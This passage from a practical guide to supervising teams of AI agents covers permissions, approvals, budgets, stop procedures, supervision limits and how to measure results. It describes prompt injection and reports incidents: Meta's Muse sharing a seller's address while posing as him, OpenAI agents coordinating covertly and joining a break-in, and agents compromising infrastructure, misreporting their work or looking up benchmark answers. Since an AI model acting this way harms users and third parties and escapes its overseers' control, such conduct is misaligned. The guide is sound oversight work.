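Suppose a choir is planning a tour of five cities and puts five agents on the job, one for each city. Each agent compares 20 hostels that can take 40 singers and drafts enquiries to the best three. Before they start, the organiser might settle their rights like this:

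| Question | Answer for the choir |
|---|---|
| What may the agents read? | Public websites, the tour dates and a list of requirements, but not the membership list or anyone's email |
| What may they change? | One sheet each in a shared spreadsheet |
| What may they spend? | $12 each on tokens and nothing on rooms |
| What may they send? | Nothing. They write drafts, and the organiser sends them |
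| May they start subagents? | Yes, but only to read websites, and out of the same $12 |
| When must they stop? | After three hours at the latest |

### Limits that software enforces

Limits belong in the software wherever possible, with instructions in the brief as a backup. An agent told not to leak the membership list might leak it anyway, but it can't if the software prevents it from opening the list.

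*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company limits Codex, the coding agent its programmers use. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that determines which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. It can visit expected websites, can't visit blocked ones, and has to ask before visiting unfamiliar ones. Administrators set the most important limits, which individual programmers can't override.

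Subagents usually inherit the permissions of the agent that started them. According to Anthropic's manual for agent teams, Claude Code teammates start with the lead's permission settings, so if the lead runs without permission checks, the whole team does too. Codex subagents work under the sandbox limits of the session that started them. This is convenient, but it can give every agent a permission that only one needs.

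It also makes prompt injection more dangerous. In this attack, a web page contains text that looks like an instruction to the agent, such as "send the files in this folder to the following address". The attack does the most harm when the same agent reads strangers' pages, holds private documents and can send messages. A team can split up these rights, so that the agents that browse the web can't read private documents or send messages. The split is never complete, because the browsing agents' reports can carry the same text to the lead agent.

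### Acting in the user's name

Personal assistant agents show what can happen when an agent deals with other people for its user. Meta released one called Muse in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent can fill in forms, book travel and negotiate. Users choose which apps it can reach and whether it can send email or only read it. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, and it pays with a card number that works only once. It is supposed to ask before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and it keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do.

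OpenAI's version, called dots, launched the same month. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the journalist Casey Newton tried one, and it declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. These are small tasks, but if an agent declines an invitation by mistake, the person may not be invited again.

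Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) retells the Guardian's report of a sale that Meta's AI agent, Muse, arranged without the seller's knowledge. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within days of its release, Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was outside, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" The buyer, who thought he had been talking to Robb, left after 20 minutes when nobody came out.

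Robb had let Muse handle conversations with buyers and had entered his address as the pickup location. He says he never gave it permission to share the address or accept offers. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on ones it already had. Both are possible, because "handle my buyers" can cover nearly everything Muse did. Meta's two examples of actions that need approval are emails and purchases, and a Marketplace message is neither.

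A better instruction would have separated what Muse could know from what it could do with the information. It could have read, "Accept $80 or more. Ask me before you give anyone my address or agree on a time. Never tell anyone where I am." Even that might not have been enough. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Robb later told Muse to stop sharing his address, but when he tested it with friends, Muse shared it again. Deleting the address from Muse would have been safer.

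The buyer also had no way of knowing that he was dealing with an agent. A group of large banks has proposed that everyone involved in a transaction should know when an AI agent is taking part and for whom it is acting. *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a small test of this on Loosemore's own website for looking up bin collection days. The site has two separate entrances for software, but Muse used the pages meant for people and did not declare itself. Amazon gave this lack of transparency as its public reason for blocking Muse.

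Who is responsible for an agent's error depends partly on where the user lives. Bambridge (2026) reported in *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* that Meta's terms make it responsible for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK than in the US. Muse's purchases come with some protection against lost goods, price drops and unwanted items, but Meta's list doesn't cover a leaked address or a bad bargain. Whatever the terms are, the other party will probably complain first to the person whose name was on the messages.

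### Which acts need approval

It makes sense to set limits based on what an action could lead to, since an agent can use the same button to send a harmless question or a home address.

| Act | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading a public page or editing a draft | No approval, but the software keeps a log |
| Spending small amounts | No approval up to a fixed total |
| Sending a message, sharing personal details or accepting terms | A person approves each one |
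| Signing a contract, deleting the only copy of something or giving an agent more rights | A person does it |

Requests for approval should be rare enough for the user to read each one. Someone who has clicked "allow" 40 times in a morning is unlikely to read the 41st request closely. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option saves clicks but also approves later actions they haven't seen.

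OpenAI reduces the number further with a separate subagent, which receives the planned action and some recent context. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has clearly authorised. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the subagent approves something it shouldn't. Dots have a similar check before they act, and users can add their own rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

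### Budgets, deadlines and stopping everything

A team can waste money much faster than one agent, because every agent keeps spending until somebody notices the problem. If the choir's agents each spend 10 cents a minute, a half-hour delay in noticing costs $15, a quarter of the budget. On Willison's estimate of token prices, the Navier–Stokes swarm cost about $74,000 an hour, so the same delay would have cost about $37,000.

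The spending cap should cover the whole run as well as each agent. Otherwise, an agent that has reached its own limit can start a subagent with a new limit. The system should also stop assigning new tasks once it has spent about 80% of the budget. If it waits until the budget is gone, the lead agent may have no money left to combine the results, and the user will have paid for unfinished work.

Stopping a team takes more than closing a window. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and Anthropic's manual warns that Claude Code teammates finish their current request before they shut down. This order should work for most teams:

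1. Stop the lead or script, so that it can't start more agents.
2. Stop the agents that are running.
3. Disconnect their accounts and cancel their passwords or access keys, in case one of them is still running or has left a scheduled task behind.
4. Save the logs before anyone deletes or restarts anything.
5. List what has already left the system, such as messages and payments, because stopping the agents won't bring these back.

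OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users can pause a dot at any time. They should try this on a harmless job first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system for the company's own training and research jobs, which can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A 35-second delay would cost about $700 at the Navier–Stokes swarm's rate of spending.

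### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study the control of several robots by one person call the number a person can handle "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University described it in 2003. If an agent can work unattended for *N* minutes and each intervention takes *I* minutes, then

agents per person = N/I + 1

If each agent works unattended for 25 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of review, one person can supervise six agents. While one agent works, the person can review the other five for 5 minutes each. If each review takes 15 minutes, the limit drops to 2.7, so one person can't keep up with three agents.

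Several agents may finish at once and have to wait for review, and at other times the person has nothing to review. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that the agents finish one after another. The table uses the same averages of 25 and 5 minutes, but both times vary at random (with an exponential distribution). An agent waiting for review does nothing else.

| Agents | Time the person is busy | Average wait for a review | Reviews per hour |
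|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 2 minutes | 5.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 7 minutes | 9.7 |
| 10 | 98% | 21 minutes | 11.8 |
| 20 | 100% | 70 minutes | 12.0 |

Going from ten agents to twenty makes the screen look twice as busy, but the person completes almost no more reviews and the wait more than triples.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between agents. If the person needs three minutes to remember what each agent was doing, an intervention takes eight minutes instead of five, and the number of agents falls from six to about four. Frequent interruptions lower the number much more, so one long review is better than five short ones. For an agent that needs one minute of attention every five minutes, the formula also gives a fan-out of six, but adding three minutes of switching each time reduces it to just over two.

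Fan-out doesn't account for missed errors, which is its most misleading omission. Cutting each review to two and a half minutes raises the fan-out to 11, even if the reviewer no longer notices anything. The planted-error test for verifiers also works for people: a colleague can hide ten mistakes among the results to show the user how many they still catch at the end of a long session.

### What supervisors report

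Most of the programmers who describe supervising several agents limit themselves to a few. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) sets his limit at three to four, and writes that three well-reviewed agents give him more usable work than six he only half supervises. He typically plans a two-hour session with three agents and allows 30 minutes to review each one's work. The formula gives five agents when each works alone for two hours and needs a 30-minute review, so his limit is lower.

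Osmani thinks part of the reason is a constant background worry that an agent he hasn't checked for 20 minutes may be going wrong. He also quotes Willison, who says that running four agents in parallel leaves a person worn out by 11 in the morning. The limit depends on the work. Two agents on new design problems can be more tiring than four on routine changes, and a vague brief means the person has to keep stepping in.

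In April, Osmani wrote that decisions which come up during a run can't wait in a queue like email. In May, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) recommended letting finished work pile up and reviewing it in batches. The two positions are compatible only if the brief has already settled most of the decisions. He also advises having agents provide tests or screenshots for the routine parts, and keeping hard problems out of the parallel work. The number of agents should then match how fast the person can review properly. He puts that number in the low single digits for most people.

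In *Genie Lessons*, the programmer Kent Beck makes the more basic objection that swarms often move the work of coordination from the system to the engineer. He would rather describe the result he wants and be told whether it is feasible and what it will cost than manage which agent does what.

These are the experiences of a few expert programmers, none of whom measured how many mistakes they missed. Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warns that extended use of AI wears away the skills people need to supervise it. Passi draws on earlier work on automation to argue for better design, but doesn't test how quickly these skills fade with teams of agents. If Passi is right, a supervisor should still do some of the work by hand, if only to remember what a good result looks like.

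### Should large swarms be illegal?

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that agents need human supervision and that people can supervise only a small group of them, "perhaps fewer than ten". With more than that, he says, no person or group of people could keep track of everything they do.

Davenport's main example is OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to work individually, but they found a way to exchange 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had approved. About 700 of them later took part in the break-in. Davenport also cites a Google DeepMind article that proposes having agents monitor one another, although according to the article nobody has worked out how to do this. He would have people do the monitoring.

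Others think that people should see only the exceptions. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will use thousands of agents, and reports that human approval isn't always the recommended safeguard. OpenAI's security team already works partly this way. When a security tool raises an alarm about Codex, an AI agent first reads the logs, including the user's request and any approvals. It then gives the team an analysis to help them tell normal behaviour and honest mistakes from real problems.

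Davenport is right that nobody can follow a large swarm (the Navier–Stokes agents sent about 510 messages a minute) and that the risk of misconduct grows with the number of agents. But his limit of ten is a guess. If Osmani's experience is typical, it is too high for work that needs close reading. It is unnecessarily low for work with a reliable automatic check, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, which nobody had to read the agents' messages to verify.

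The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much damage they can do. Three hundred agents that can only read files in a sandbox threaten privacy less than one agent that has someone's home address and permission to chat with strangers. A ban on large swarms would not have helped Robb, and a company could get around it by running a hundred separate teams of ten.

Supervision by agents also has weak points. An AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat in Vaid's experiment, but verifiers often overlook the same problems as the workers. Muse already has a supervising agent, the Sentinel, and Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. If the Sentinel worked as Meta describes, it approved the messages to Robb's buyer. It may have had no reason to object unless someone had told it that the address was private.

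Sending people only the exceptions doesn't remove the limit on their attention either. Suppose a swarm takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a supervising agent catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. A person then receives about 109 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes more than three and a half hours. With ten times as many agents, it would take 36 hours a day, and about ten harmful actions a day would still go unnoticed.

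It seems better to limit what agents can do than how many there are. A large swarm can be reasonable if it works in a sealed environment, has a strong automatic check and can't affect anyone outside. For agents that send messages, spend money or change things that are hard to restore, the number should depend on how many of their actions people can properly review. Developers can also be wrong about whether an environment is sealed, as OpenAI was with the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

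### A supervision plan for five agents

The choir's organiser can't watch five agents for three hours, but the plan below requires only about two hours of attention in total.

| Stage | What the agents do | What the organiser does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | One agent tries a short sample job | Sets the limits, then stops the agent to check that this works | 20 |
| First checkpoint | Each agent covers three hostels and pauses | Compares one entry per city with the hostel's website and corrects the brief | 15 |
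| Main run | Each agent covers the other 17 | Nothing, unless an alert arrives | 0 |
| Second checkpoint | The agents wait | Checks four random entries per city against the websites | 60 |
| Enquiries | Each agent drafts three | Reads and sends all 15 | 30 |

The first checkpoint comes early because a mistake in the brief affects every entry. If the agents have all recorded the price per room instead of per person, the organiser has to correct only 15 entries rather than 100.

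**Logs.** The software should write the log, since agents sometimes misreport what they did. The log should include every page an agent opened, every file it changed, what it spent, and every action the limits blocked. Each hostel's entry should also quote the website's wording on price and cancellation terms, which makes the close reading much faster.

The organiser should choose the sample of 20 entries at random, because agents asked for examples may pick their best. If 10 of the 100 entries are wrong, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only two are wrong, the chance is 36%, so a clean sample doesn't mean every entry is right. The organiser should also check each hostel's price and terms when sending it an enquiry.

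**Stopping conditions.** Some problems affect one city and others call for stopping the whole team.

| What happens | What to stop |
|---|---|
| An agent spends its $12 or repeats the same search three times | That agent |
| Two of a city's four sampled entries are wrong | That city's work, until an agent has redone the whole sheet |
| The same mistake turns up in two cities | The whole team, because the brief is probably at fault |
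| An agent tries to send a message, make a booking or open the membership list | The whole team |
| No agent completes an entry for 30 minutes | The whole team |
| The run reaches $60 or three hours | The whole team |
| Every city has 20 complete entries and three drafts | The whole team, even if there is money left |

The software can enforce the limits on money and time, and block forbidden actions, without waiting for the organiser. After an unplanned stop, the organiser should read the log and change the brief or the agents' rights before restarting, because the same agents with the same instructions will probably do the same thing again.

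## Measuring what a team run is worth

A team can stay within its limits, stop on time and still produce nothing worth its cost. Whether a run looks successful depends heavily on what the user measures. The table lists five measures, from the easiest to collect to the one that matters most.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can rise while the next one stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and agent-workdays | Text processed and hours run | Agents repeat searches and send one another messages |
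| Lines of code or pages | The amount written | Agents use more words for the same content |
| Finished tasks | Tasks that agents mark as complete | Agents hand in work that fails review, or do the same task twice |
| Accepted results | Work that passes review and that someone uses without redoing it | Agents do good work that nobody needed |
| Effect on the goal | For the museum guide, how much more visitors get out of the paintings | |

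### Why the lower measures mislead

An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, regardless of what the agents produce. If all 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes swarm ran for the full 88 hours, the run totalled 110,000 agent-workdays.

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded the messages and file changes in 1,902 runs in which agents wrote small Python programs. Runs that passed the same tests could differ severalfold in how many messages and tokens they used. When eight agents worked from a specification with only four parts, the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything.

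Token use is also easy to inflate. Fortune (2026) reported that some employees ran useless tasks to climb their companies' token rankings. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI by token use, and 57% called this ineffective.

Lines of code at least measure something the agents produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much this increased their research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, a standard economic formula gives a gain in total output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The gain could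 be below 2 times if the new code is much wordier than the old. Others at METR disagree with the estimate, but no version of it is close to eight.

Counting finished tasks avoids the problem of wordy code, but people and agents can split the same work into more tasks. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by having three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex. This is better than counting changes, but such estimates can be far off. When METR tried something similar, a model estimated that one contribution had taken about 7 hours, while the person who made it reported 40.

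Even accepted work may have little value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people said AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Kwa gives examples from METR of code that nobody would have written by hand, such as code that redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

A run's effect on the goal is usually slow to appear and depends on much besides the agents. Accepted results are therefore the best measure for comparing runs, as long as the user sometimes checks whether anyone would be worse off without them.

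### Cost per accepted result

*Cost-of-Pass* supplies the basic calculation, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) counts mainly the price of tokens, but most agents' work also needs a person to review it, and failed attempts take up review time too. The full calculation is

cost per accepted result = (running cost + review cost) / share accepted

It assumes that the user repeats a failed job until a result passes, and that every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of passing. The figures in this table are invented.

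| | One agent | Team | Team with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $20 | $60 | $60 |
| Review by a person | $50 | $75 | $25 |
| Share accepted | 70% | 77% | 77% |
| Cost per accepted result | $100 | $175 | $110 |

The team does better work, but each accepted result costs $75 more. A higher pass rate alone could not make the team cheaper, because even if every result passed, each would cost $135, compared with $100 for the single agent. Over 100 jobs with one attempt each, the single agent costs $7,000 and delivers 70 accepted results, while the team costs $13,500 and delivers 77, so the seven extra results cost about $930 each.

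A verifier that reduces the cost of the person's review to $25 brings the team's cost per accepted result close to the single agent's, ignoring the small cost of running the verifier. But if the single agent also had a verifier, and its review cost also fell by two thirds, to about $17, each of its accepted results would cost about $52. For this reason, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends giving both sides of a comparison the same verifier.

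Including the cost of human review can also change which set-up is cheapest per solved task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compares four coding set-ups on 300 tasks. The most accurate solved 76.7% at $0.52 per task, and the cheapest solved 65.7% at $0.10. Each solved task cost $0.68 with the accurate set-up and $0.16 with the cheap one. If a person also has to review each attempt, the accurate set-up becomes cheaper per solved task once a review costs more than about $2.40, which is less than a minute and a half of the reviewer's time at $100 an hour.

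For a job that runs every day, cost per successful attempt may be the wrong measure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 18 models that attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. When the models were ranked by total cost per task completed in all 20 attempts, Astra came second and Sol third.

All these figures depend on the check that decides what counts as a success. Because an agent read old answers despite instructions not to, *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) enforced such rules in software and recalculated each result independently.

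### Earlier answers and later faults

A team may be worth its higher price if it finishes sooner. Suppose an attempt and its review take seven hours with one agent and four with the team. Counting failed attempts, an accepted result takes on average 10 hours with one agent (7/0.7) and about 5.2 with the team (4/0.77). The team without a verifier costs $75 more and saves 4.8 hours, so it pays if each hour saved is worth more than about $16. Those hours may be worth nothing if nobody will read the result until Monday.

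The price put on a reviewer's time can matter just as much. When one person supervises so many agents that finished work is already waiting for review, an extra hour of review delays everything else in the queue, so it costs more than the reviewer's wage.

The calculation should also include the cost of repairing faults that appear after acceptance. Suppose a full review leaves a hidden fault in 5% of accepted results, the shorter review leaves one in 20%, and each fault costs $400 to repair. Repairs then add $20 per result after a full review and $80 after the shorter one. This brings the team's total to $195 with the full review and $190 with the verifier and shorter review, so the verifier saves only $5 per result. If a fault is so bad that someone has to redo the work, the user should remove that result from the count of accepted results.

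### People misjudge their own speed

People can be badly wrong about whether agents saved them time, although asking them would be much easier than measuring it. The best-known evidence is METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI.

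| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| AI experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%. The programmers mostly used an AI code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial is now a poor guide to how AI tools affect programmers' speed. Their mistake is still worth remembering, because they thought the tools had sped them up even though they had just done the work themselves.

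METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut the time per task by 18% for the ten returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers the data a very weak guide to the size of the effect, although the results look like progress.

Some developers refused to take part in the trial because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have led more developers to refuse.

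Developers who used several agents also found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while they waited for an agent.

METR therefore plans to try other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. Assigning by developer stops people from holding back individual tasks, but it makes recruitment harder, and METR expects it to be less able to detect an effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates what the missing tasks and developers might have added. Using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large effects, it estimates a speedup of about 20%.

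Comparing a team with a single agent should be easier than comparing AI with no AI, since nobody has to give up their tools. Overlapping work is still a problem, so it is better to count the accepted results and the person's total hours over a week than to time each task.

### Running a fair comparison

The user should list the jobs before deciding who does them, or the team may get the jobs that suit it. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), for example, single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams, but only because they had most of the jobs that needed long reasoning. If possible, the team and the single agent should both attempt every job. If a job can be done only once, a coin toss should decide which of them gets it.

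The budgets in a comparison need as much care as the jobs. Running the team and the single agent at their normal settings, as in Vals AI's tests, shows what would happen if the user switched, but only a second comparison with equal budgets shows whether teamwork itself helped. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule is useful when the budgets can't be matched exactly. A team has shown a gain only if it beats a single agent with at least as large a budget. If a single agent with no larger a budget does as well, the team has no advantage.

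Giving a team and a single agent the same limit doesn't guarantee that they use the same amount. When Tran and Kiela allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash 10,000 thinking tokens, a single agent used only about 1,270 by one count, and the provider's count was unreliable. The user should therefore record money, tokens and elapsed time for each run. The resources used to find a good team design count as well. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, testers tried 20 team designs with no real advantage and picked the best. When they didn't account for the search, they wrongly concluded 24.6% of the time that the chosen design beat a single agent, compared with 2.0% under a stricter procedure.

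One run of each arrangement is not enough to compare them reliably. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, compared two ways for agents to share warnings about failed actions. On an agent's first attempt there were no warnings to share, so the two set-ups were practically identical, but their success rates on 100 customer-service tasks differed by 18 percentage points. In a repeat, the difference was 3 points in the other direction. The gains reported for seven of ten recently published team designs are smaller than this noise. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured the noise with one model on one benchmark, so those gains may still be real, but the experiments need repeating.

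Small differences in quality take many jobs to detect. A user would need about 620 jobs for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of telling an acceptance rate of 77% from one of 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, and few users have that many. A large difference in cost, such as $70 against $135 per attempt, can be detected after a few dozen jobs, so a small test can often show whether a team is too expensive even if it can't show whether its work is better.

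The agents' names and progress notes should be removed from each result before review so that the reviewer doesn't know which arrangement produced it. Somebody else should read a sample of the logs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and found by reading logs that some had looked up a benchmark's answers online and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. A reviewer who saw only the final answers would have missed both. After a few weeks, the user should count the hours people spent repairing or redoing each arrangement's work.

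### The expenditure horizon

Cost per accepted result describes one way of running a job at one budget. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which takes into account how results change as spending grows. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which agents and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones, assuming that agents run out of useful ideas sooner.

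METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. It used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model to calculate that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It then ran six AI models on the problem for up to five days and $10,000 each.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. On a budget of $1,000, Opus was therefore a better choice than people. On $10,000, people would have gained about 4% at METR's rate, while Opus gained about 1.5%. The best time to switch from agents to people is before the horizon, once another dollar spent on agents brings a smaller gain than another dollar spent on people would.

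Some of the gains in the trial also shrank or disappeared on closer inspection. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR reran their final versions, because it had come from random variation in training times. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 good enough to merge, but these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the two models' speedup.

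METR explains why doubling the spending doesn't double the gain. If agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second group of the same agents will mostly look for what the first has already found. A user can check for this by plotting the results of one agent and of a team at several budgets. If both curves flatten at the same level, the extra agents at most reach that level faster.

The dollar figures are much less reliable than the idea behind them. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR's software also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. The measure works only for problems with a clear score and steady progress, and it leaves out people who work with agents. Newer models have probably pushed the horizon up since July. If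 agents ever match people at every budget, the curves will not cross, so there will be no horizon to report.

### What standard benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks report only the share of tasks that agents complete, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* points out. Many were designed for single agents. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, lists what benchmark scores omit about teams, including duplicated work, communication overhead and recovery when one agent fails.

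Duplicated work is easy to measure from a task list. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) defines the duplicate-work rate as the share of completed tasks that another agent had already completed. In a simulation of 32 simple artificial agents with no coordination, the rate was 78%, so 100 completions covered only 22 different tasks. A real team with a shared task list should do far better.

To measure what coordination costs in quality, *Silo-Bench* (2026) divides the information for a problem among several agents and compares them with one agent that has all of it. The loss is

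1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

If the single agent solves 80% of the problems and the team 60%, the team has lost 25% of the single agent's performance. Teams of two lost 15% to 49%, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder problems. This comparison favours the single agent, because in many real jobs the information would not fit into one agent's context window.

A score also doesn't show where a team went wrong. Destefanis and Aste gave eight agents one step each of an invoice calculation, and all ten runs failed for the same reason. The agents had to agree whether to round at every step or only once at the end. They discussed this in every run but never agreed. A benchmark would record ten failures without showing that the fault lay in how the agents' steps fit together rather than in any single step.

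Recovery needs a separate test. The user can stop one agent halfway through a trial run and see whether the others notice, how long they take to replace its work and how much the replacement costs. If the choir's five agents normally deliver 100 usable hostel entries, and stopping one after its tenth leaves 90, the other agents have not taken over the missing ten. Repeating the test with an agent that keeps running but hands in empty entries is also worthwhile, since a lead that notices a crash may still accept a blank row as finished work.

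## What heavy users of agents have gained

Few organisations run as many agents as OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2026 both companies published figures on how their own staff use them. OpenAI's figures are more detailed. OpenAI sells these agents, so it has an interest in reporting gains, though it mentions many of the reasons for caution itself.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) appeared on 6 September and covers the year up to mid-August. Its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), appeared on 18 November and extends the figures to October. The table lists the figures in order, from those that measure activity to those that measure effect. The $14 figure comes from a blog post by the investor Tunguz. The October figures and the success rates come from two news summaries, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026)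 and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| What OpenAI measured | Spring | Mid-August | October | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily agent use, median researcher | $14 | Over $600 | $2,400 | Activity |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | | Over $7,000 | $23,000 | Activity |
| Agent-workdays for each researcher's workday | Under 1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | Activity |
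| Experiments per active experimenter | | Highest since January 2025 | | Amount of work |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours finished without help | 23% | | 46% | Finished tasks |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours finished without help | 13% | | 35% | Finished tasks |

OpenAI says its researchers are contributing code faster, but that the amount of code is hard to interpret because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain equipment.

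### Hours and dollars

An agent that runs for 24 hours logs three eight-hour agent-workdays, so each researcher would reach about the August figure of 3.1 by keeping one agent running continuously. Tunguz asks whether the "3x" is anything more than that. Reaching October's figure of 5.7 would take two such agents.

Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported the August figure as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objects that the figure measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. OpenAI itself calls it "effort", a vaguer and more flattering term than running time. OpenAI repeats the 3.1 figure, without the research team's warnings, in an essay about what businesses can now afford to do.

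Some of the extra hours go to useful work that doesn't produce experiments. In January, OpenAI's agents spent most of their tokens on code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring of training runs had also grown noticeably. An agent that watches a run all night and finds nothing wrong logs about one and a half agent-workdays. That monitoring may be worth the money, but it makes running time a poor measure of how much research got done.

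The dollar figures need a similar correction, because they value the tokens at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, not at what running the agents costs OpenAI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes researchers as using up to $23,000 worth a day, but that figure is the 90th percentile, so a tenth of them used more. OpenAI says the rise partly reflects more expensive models and changes in how models behave, so usage can become more expensive without growing. Between mid-August and October, the value of the median researcher's use quadrupled, while average running time did not quite double. A median and an average aren't exactly comparable, but an hour of agent time seems to have become about twice as expensive.

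Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted the trend with breakpoints, which let the growth rate change at the dates where growth seems to speed up or slow down. Use can't keep doubling every month for long, because another year of it would bring the median researcher to nearly $10 million a day. EconoTimes reports that the median rose 62% from September to October, a doubling about every six weeks, while the 90th percentile still slightly more than doubled.

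Willison noticed that median spending had been fairly flat at around $150 a day before it rose sharply from late July. The jump may not all reflect progress. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its training ran on after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and teams then had to rebuild their workflows under tighter restrictions. Agents are good at that sort of repair, so some of the extra spending may only have restored what researchers could do in June. A switch to a more expensive model could also have raised the median.

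### Tasks finished without help

The success rates are much closer to what a person running a team wants to know. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge from the records whether agents had done what a researcher asked, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. The September report left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, and found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November report used an updated method and gave the rate of success without any intervention, so its rates can't be compared directly with September's.

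An agent that fails more than half the time can still save work. For example, it can save a researcher time on a three-hour task, even if the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails.

| Time spent briefing and checking | Saved at 23% success | Saved at 46% success |
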